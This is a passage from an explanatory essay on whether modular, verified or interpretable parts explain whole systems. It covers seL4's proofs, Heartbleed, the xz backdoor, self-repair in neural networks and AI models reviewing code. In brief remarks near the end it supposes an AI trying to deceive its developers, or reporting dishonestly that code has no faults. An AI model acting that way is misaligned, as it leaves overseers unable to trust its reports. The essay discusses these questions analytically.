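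Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, also combine parts in a simple way. In their system, CLIPPER, a language model writes one rule at a time. After each rule, the examples that the program still gets wrong count for more, and the language model gets a new sample for writing the next rule. Each rule has a weight, and the program adds up the weights of the rules that match. If two "spam" rules with weights of 0.9 and 0.4 match a message, and the starting value is −0.6, the total is 0.7 and the program classifies the message as spam. Someone checking that decision can ignore every rule that didn't match.

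CLIPPER averaged 83.6% accuracy on five text datasets after learning from 750 labelled examples in each. Two of the datasets were for spotting spam and three were for judging whether a review is positive. An older rule learner that could test for the same words got 74.0%. CLIPPER also sorted bank customers' questions into five kinds with 92% accuracy after 200 examples.

Writing rules one by one seems to help. On tables of data, such as records for predicting income, programs that the language model wrote all at once made more errors than rules written one by one, and the gap grew with more training examples. The rule sets were short, with a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules depending on the set-up.

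| Task | Program without networks | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.9% | 98.8% (neural network) |
| Pictures of clothing | 88.5% | 90.9% (neural network) |
| Types of scar | 81.0% | 71.0% (neural network) |
| AI-written or human text | 98.8 (F1 score) | 99.0 (best existing detector) |
| Spam and reviews, five collections | 83.6% | 74.0% (older rule learner) |

The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. Each of the five tasks has a small, fixed set of possible answers. None of these programs can hold a conversation or sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

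Generated code can do much more when the images are simple. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had Codex write and repeatedly improve a program to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. An early version scored 387 because the ball got stuck in a loop that hit no new bricks. Codex found the loop in a recording and added a rule that shifts the paddle slightly when the score stops rising. After further corrections, the program reached the maximum score of 864.

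That version read the ball's position from the game's memory. Codex then replaced this part with code that finds the ball, paddle and bricks by their colours on the screen, but kept the same method for deciding where to move. This separation is close to Parnas's information hiding. The new version also reached 864 after a few adjustments.

Weng also argues that line count is a poor measure of how hard such a program is to maintain. A 500-line program with clear boundaries and good tests may be easy to work on, while an 80-line program can be a "time bomb" if every line affects all the others. But the lowest-level parts of a Breakout program are unusually easy to write, because a few lines of code can find a ball that always has the same colour. Weng cannot imagine an agent succeeding with Python code alone on ImageNet, where a program would have to tell fur from carpet.

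## Whether understanding the parts gives an understanding of the whole

Parts that each work correctly can still fail in combination. Suppose a hospital's prescribing program has one module that limits each dose of paracetamol to 1,000 milligrams and another that allows up to eight doses a day. Each module works as described, yet the program can prescribe 8,000 milligrams a day, twice the usual maximum.

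### One behaviour and all behaviours

If a doctor asks why one patient got 8,000 milligrams, a programmer can trace that prescription through the few modules that produced it. In the imaginary system of 5 million lines, a question like this took 1,300 lines of reading. Finding out whether the program ever exceeds the maximum dose is much harder. One excessive prescription is enough to prove that it does, but otherwise the programmer has to rule out every combination of patients and settings. With 10,000 modules, almost 50 million pairs might interact badly, and so might larger groups.

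A guarantee at an interface can remove most of the work of checking a program. Suppose a program has 10,000 modules, and every prescription passes through a final module that rejects any daily total above 4,000 milligrams. Someone checking that the program enforces this limit has to read only the final module, provided no other module can bypass it. But any of the other 9,999 might send an order straight to the pharmacy or overwrite the final module's memory, so that condition is a claim about all of them. If the operating system's kernel makes such actions impossible, nobody has to read the other modules, but the guarantee then depends on the kernel working correctly.

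### A kernel with a proof

In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a mathematical proof that the C code of their kernel, seL4, does only what its specification allows. seL4 is far smaller than Linux because it is a *microkernel*, which leaves file systems, networking and nearly all drivers to ordinary programs. The researchers' paper, *seL4*, reports 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which specifies individual processor instructions.

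The proof covers every possible input, which testing can't do. The researchers give the example of a line of C that divides x by y if x is smaller than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Testing it with x = 4 and y = 2, then with x = 8 and y = 16, runs both branches without error. But if x is 0 and y is −1, the program divides by zero.

The original proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each of the 7,500 lines of C it covers. It took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and 9 into tools that other projects could reuse. The researchers thought a similar kernel would take six person-years. They and their successors have since extended the proof to more processors and to security properties, and the seL4 Foundation's *Fact Sheet* now gives its length as 1.3 million lines.

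Modularity inside the kernel helped less with this than one might expect. Much of the proof concerns *invariants*, rules that must hold at all times. For example, the kernel keeps a list of programs waiting to run, and each entry has to point back to the one before it. The researchers had to show that the code handling the list preserves this rule and that nothing else in the kernel can break it. In the first of the proof's two main stages, invariants took 80% of the effort. Later, the researchers added a feature that changed less than 5% of the code but violated some of the invariants. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. Another feature, which only ran existing operations in sequence, took less than a week to prove.

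Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length. Dividing a system into ten equal modules could ideally cut the work to a tenth, since 10 × (1/10)² = 1/10, although the modules' interfaces would add to the specification. Heiser adds that seL4 can't benefit much because its functions depend heavily on each other.

The benefit comes in the software that runs on top of the kernel. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, puts each module in a separate program that can communicate only through channels the system's designer has set up. Most modules in one example system have fewer than 500 lines of code. Because seL4 enforces the interfaces, people can verify each module on its own, and early trials suggest that automatic tools can do this. Parnas relied on programmers to respect the boundaries between modules, but seL4 stops a LionsOS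 module from crossing them even if its programmer makes a mistake.

### What the proof leaves out

According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof holds only if the hardware works, the assembly code is right, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct initial state. It also assumes that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. A faulty driver for such a device could undermine the whole proof, so someone has to verify the driver too. The original proof also trusted the compiler, but on some processors automatic tools now check the compiled program against the C code.

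The record since 2009 fits this list closely. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a violation of the specification in the verified code, while small defects have turned up in every kind of unverified code. For instance, the proofs assume that cache management is correct, but in July 2026 developers fixed a possible crash in cache maintenance on older Arm processors, according to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026).

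No member of the original team could keep the whole proof in mind, and a printout would have filled about 3,500 pages. A small program checks the proof, and people read the specification and the assumptions. So people can get a reliable answer about every behaviour of a system without reading all of its code or proof. They still have to make sure that the specification describes what they want, which the proof can't do for them. The proof also doesn't explain everything they might ask about, such as why a particular program is running slowly.

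### Heartbleed and xz

Most software has no such proof, and people trust it partly because it is modular and its source is public. Two well-known failures show that this trust can be misplaced.

OpenSSL is a code library that encrypts connections for a large share of the world's websites. In 2012 it gained a feature called a heartbeat, in which one computer sends a short message, states its length, and gets the same message back. The code didn't compare the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send one byte, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to the message in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or encryption keys. This fault, known as Heartbleed, went unnoticed for about two years.

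Seeing the fault required reading only a few dozen lines, but nobody had read them with the right question in mind. Modularity helped with the repair, which took only a few lines in one place, but did little to contain the damage. OpenSSL shared its memory with the web server that used it, so a fault in one module exposed data that belonged to others. Reading all of the web server's own code would not have revealed the fault.

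The *xz Utils backdoor* of 2024 was deliberate. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on xz, a set of tools for compressing files, for more than two years, became one of its maintainers, and then released two versions containing hidden code. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loaded another library, which loaded the xz library. Through this chain, the hidden code altered how the login program checked encryption keys, so that anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on the machine.

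Reading the public source would not have been enough to find the backdoor in XZ Utils. The harmful code was inside files that looked like damaged test samples, and the instructions that extracted it were in the packaged releases but not in the public repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor about five weeks after the first release containing it, because logins took half a second longer than usual. He noticed a change in the whole system's behaviour and traced it to one part, which would have been much harder in a program without identifiable parts.

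A proof like seL4's would rule out Heartbleed by showing that the code never reads outside the memory set aside for each piece of data. Ruling out the xz backdoor would also require checking the compiled program, because the source people read didn't match what ran. An enforced boundary might have protected against both. If the compression library had run as a separate program with no channel to the login program, its developers' honesty would have mattered much less. In both cases, the names and divisions in the source showed how the modules were supposed to interact, but nothing enforced this when the program ran.

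### Parts that compensate for each other

A further difficulty with neural networks is that removing one part can change how the others behave. In *self-repair*, the remaining parts make up for some of the effect of the removal. Suppose attention head A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer. Head B normally adds nothing, but adds 2 points if A is missing. Removing only A lowers the score by 1, and removing only B does nothing. A researcher who tests heads one at a time would conclude that A matters a little and B not at all, even though removing both lowers the score by 3.

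In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues described the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. When they switched off the mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, the model's preference for that name fell by only about 5%, because several backup heads took over the copying. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same effect between whole attention layers in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. Their model had been trained without dropout, so no parts had been switched off during its training.

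Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes more than made up for the loss. Part of it comes from a step near the end of the model that rescales the activations to a standard size. Removing one head's contribution makes the total smaller, so this step enlarges everything that remains, even if no component acts as a backup.

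Self-repair mostly makes parts look less important than they are, so a large and specific loss after an ablation, like the ones Han and colleagues found for arithmetic, is still good evidence that the ablated neurons matter. A small loss, like some of those they found for physical reasoning, could mean either that the neurons don't matter much or that others compensated for them.

Self-repair also makes it harder to show that a behaviour is gone. If someone switches off the part that seems to produce a harmful answer and the answer disappears in tests, another part might still produce it on other prompts. Removing parts in combination is a better test, but a large model has too many combinations to try them all.

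Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing in AI Frontiers, point out that models often behave much the same with entire layers removed. They conclude that studying components in isolation reveals far less than studying how they are organised. They also cite work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months identifying the components involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained the model's performance less well. This suggests that researchers can correctly identify what a part does in one setting and still not know what the model depends on in another.

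### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) found a way to test whether an account of a network's parts explains the whole. They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to prove something about its accuracy with less work than someone who doesn't.

Their networks had one layer and learned to pick the largest of several numbers. Suppose there are four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Running the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding at all. A simplified version of a shorter proof goes like this:

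1. From the weights, establish that the attention head looks mainly at the largest number and copies it to the output.
2. Sort the inputs into groups that share the same largest number, second-largest number and final number. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 groups.
3. For each group, calculate the most harm that the remaining number could do.
4. If the network still gives the right answer in that worst case, count the whole group as right. Otherwise, count the whole group as wrong.

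The proof groups the inputs and checks at most one case for every 64 of them. But some groups fail only because of an extreme case, and the proof then discards many inputs that the network gets right. Its guarantee may therefore not be *tight*, meaning close to the true accuracy. For example, it might guarantee 95% accuracy for a network that is really 99.9% accurate.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs tended to give looser guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter guarantees, so researchers can use the proofs to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method works for any explanation of a model's mechanism, however it was found. The method is a stricter test than asking whether a label seems to fit, because a wrong account of the attention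 head would produce a poor guarantee or none.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation typically describes a matrix of weights as a simple pattern plus small leftovers that follow no pattern. A worst-case proof has to assume that all the leftovers change the result in the harmful direction. If a million of them could each change a score by up to 1 point, the proof must allow for a change of a million points, even though the real total is usually around 1,000 if their signs are effectively random. Each further step of the calculation multiplies the exaggeration. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about the typical case, which would be shorter but no longer proofs.

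Later work has extended the method, but not yet to large models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation of networks trained on an algebraic task gave a tighter guarantee at the same length. It also describes how to build a proof, in principle, from a *crosscoder*, a single list of features that describes several layers at once. One source of error in such a proof is several features acting on the same neuron. The paper uses the size of this error to measure how much features interact, which a reader needs to know before treating them as separate parts.

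*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in image models. These circuits provably agree with the full model on every image within a continuous region, such as all slight alterations of one photograph, whereas ordinary circuit searches check agreement only on sample images. The guarantee doesn't extend beyond the region, so proving agreement around one photograph of a dog doesn't prove it for a photograph of another dog.

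A proof of average accuracy would also leave many safety questions open. If someone proves that a medical model is right at least 99% of the time, its errors could still be harmless or fatal.

### The rare cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott's edge-case argument starts from that remaining 1%. They think much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations where no simple rule gives the right answer. A compressed explanation keeps the main patterns and drops these situations, which are often the dangerous ones. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that looking for explanations can lead learners to overlook exceptions. The label "begins with S" is a small example, because it leaves out the feature's failure on the word "short".

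The argument from irreducible description length is strong against a one-paragraph summary of a model. Rao's complexity gap theorem supports it, although the theorem guarantees only that a shorter explanation is wrong somewhere. But a hierarchical description can keep the exceptions, as a hand-written grammar does in its entry for "donate".

Guarantees can also cover rare cases without describing them. The proof that seL4 never reads outside an array holds even for inputs nobody has thought of. For trained networks, though, this reply is still mostly a hope. Nobody has a complete hierarchy for a large model, and the unexplained details that weaken compact proofs may include exactly those that handle unusual inputs. The edge-case argument is therefore a good reason to distrust today's short explanations of trained networks, but it doesn't show that a readable program is impossible.

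### Methods for one context and the organisation of the whole

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook criticise what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy. They mean the practice of choosing a separate explanation method for each situation and audience, not the division of a system into modules. For example, one method highlights the features that most influenced a decision, and another tells a rejected loan applicant what would have changed the result. They accept that each can be good enough for its purpose, but argue that no number of these explanations will show how the system works as a whole or how it will respond to something new.

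The main example is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

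Kästner and Crook recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers would divide a behaviour into sub-functions, find the component that carries out each one, and then put the system back together to check the account. The work on the hand-written curve circuit in InceptionV1 roughly followed these steps. Their proposal is therefore more an argument for looking for modules than against it.

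It is harder to say how much this approach would achieve. In biology, it has produced much understanding but limited power to predict. Physiologists know very well how the heart and kidneys work together, but doctors still need trials to find out whether a new drug is safe. Similarly, people who know about CLIP's neurons know what kind of mistake to expect, but not which photographs will cause it. Kästner and Crook also accept that their approach takes more time and labour than single-purpose methods. The extra work is easier to justify for an airport weapons scanner, one of their examples, than for a music recommender.

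### Predicting an agent without running it

A more radical objection is that even a complete account of the parts would not let people predict what an advanced AI will do. A system is *computationally irreducible* if no method can predict its future state faster than letting it run. The solar system is reducible, since astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be many years from now without simulating every moment in between. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that an advanced AI acting in the world is more likely to resemble an ecosystem, where countless local interactions determine the outcome. The most efficient way to predict its behaviour would then be to run it in the same environment. Simplified models could still give reliable predictions, but only limited ones.

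The essay relies on an analogy with biology and offers no proof that trained networks are irreducible. One commenter accepted that nobody could predict an advanced AI's actions in detail, but argued that people may not need to. We can't predict AlphaZero's next chess move without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. It might likewise be possible to predict whether an AI will try to deceive its developers without predicting each of its actions. The essay's author remained somewhat pessimistic about finding even such broad facts inside a network.

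seL4 is a stronger counterexample to the general claim. Nobody can say what will be in its memory tomorrow without knowing and running the programs that use it. Yet the proof establishes that it will never crash in verified code, whatever those programs do, as long as the assumptions hold. Detailed prediction and guarantees about all behaviours are different achievements, and irreducibility rules out only the first.

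Running the system doesn't settle questions about all its behaviours either, because a thousand safe runs don't rule out an unsafe one. If an AI might do serious harm, people want the answer before they run it in the real environment. The essay's author suggests making trials less dangerous, as laboratories do with deadly viruses. The essay also quotes ecologists who say that an ecosystem's behaviour is often easy to explain in hindsight. If the same is true of AI, readable parts would still help people find the cause of a failure, even one they couldn't have predicted.

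### AI systems as readers

An AI system could read every module in 5 million lines of code, follow the interactions between them and report to people, whereas nobody will read that much to answer one question. Recent tests on ordinary software show that this works to a considerable extent.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known logic bugs, which are places where a program breaks a rule it should follow. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them when it reviewed the code without knowing the rules, and 20 when researchers told it which rule to check. When the model instead tried to argue informally that the code was correct, it found 8 without the rules and all 21 with them. A later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 without being told the rules. Some models apparently remembered the older bugs from training, but Mythos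 5.2 also found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised when asked about them.

The model was very good at finding violations of a stated rule but much less reliable at working out what the rules were. People who want to rely on AI readers should therefore put effort into writing the rules down. They also shouldn't be too reassured by a report that finds nothing, since a single unaided review by a model of this ability could miss a large share of the faults.

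An AI reader can also misjudge how a fault affects the whole system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Outside firms confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 they reviewed, though that sample was probably better than average. Among 27 published flaws with independent severity ratings, the model had overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one. It rated one flaw critical, but the software's maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to use it. The model could read the code, but the flaw's severity depended on how people set up and run the program.

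How much people have to trust the AI depends on what it reports. If it reports a fault and supplies an input that triggers it, they can confirm the fault by running the program on that input. But if it reports no faults, they have to trust that it was both thorough and honest, which brings back the original problem of trusting an opaque network. A second AI can check the first, but similar models may miss the same faults.

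A machine-checked proof avoids much of this problem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), more than four times the length of the Linux source. People can accept the proofs without trusting Claude, because an ordinary program can check every step.

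Mathematicians are in the same position with the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which takes about 17 million lines of the proof language Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core program does the checking. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. With such proofs, people trust the checker and their own reading of the statement, so the length hardly matters.

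The statement can be narrower than it sounds, though. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the library proofs cover 239 specified entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of one type of processor running Linux. They establish that the code won't crash or misuse memory under those conditions, but not that an image library decodes the right picture.

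For vision and language, writing the statement to be proved may be the hardest part. To prove that a program always recognises dogs, someone would first have to define formally which images show a dog. A definition precise enough to sort the images correctly could be about as long as the program itself, and just as hard to read. Other rules are easy to state briefly, such as that a program never opens a network connection or never prescribes more than 4,000 milligrams of paracetamol a day. An enforced interface can guarantee rules like these even when the part that recognises the dog or chooses the medicine is an unreadable neural network.
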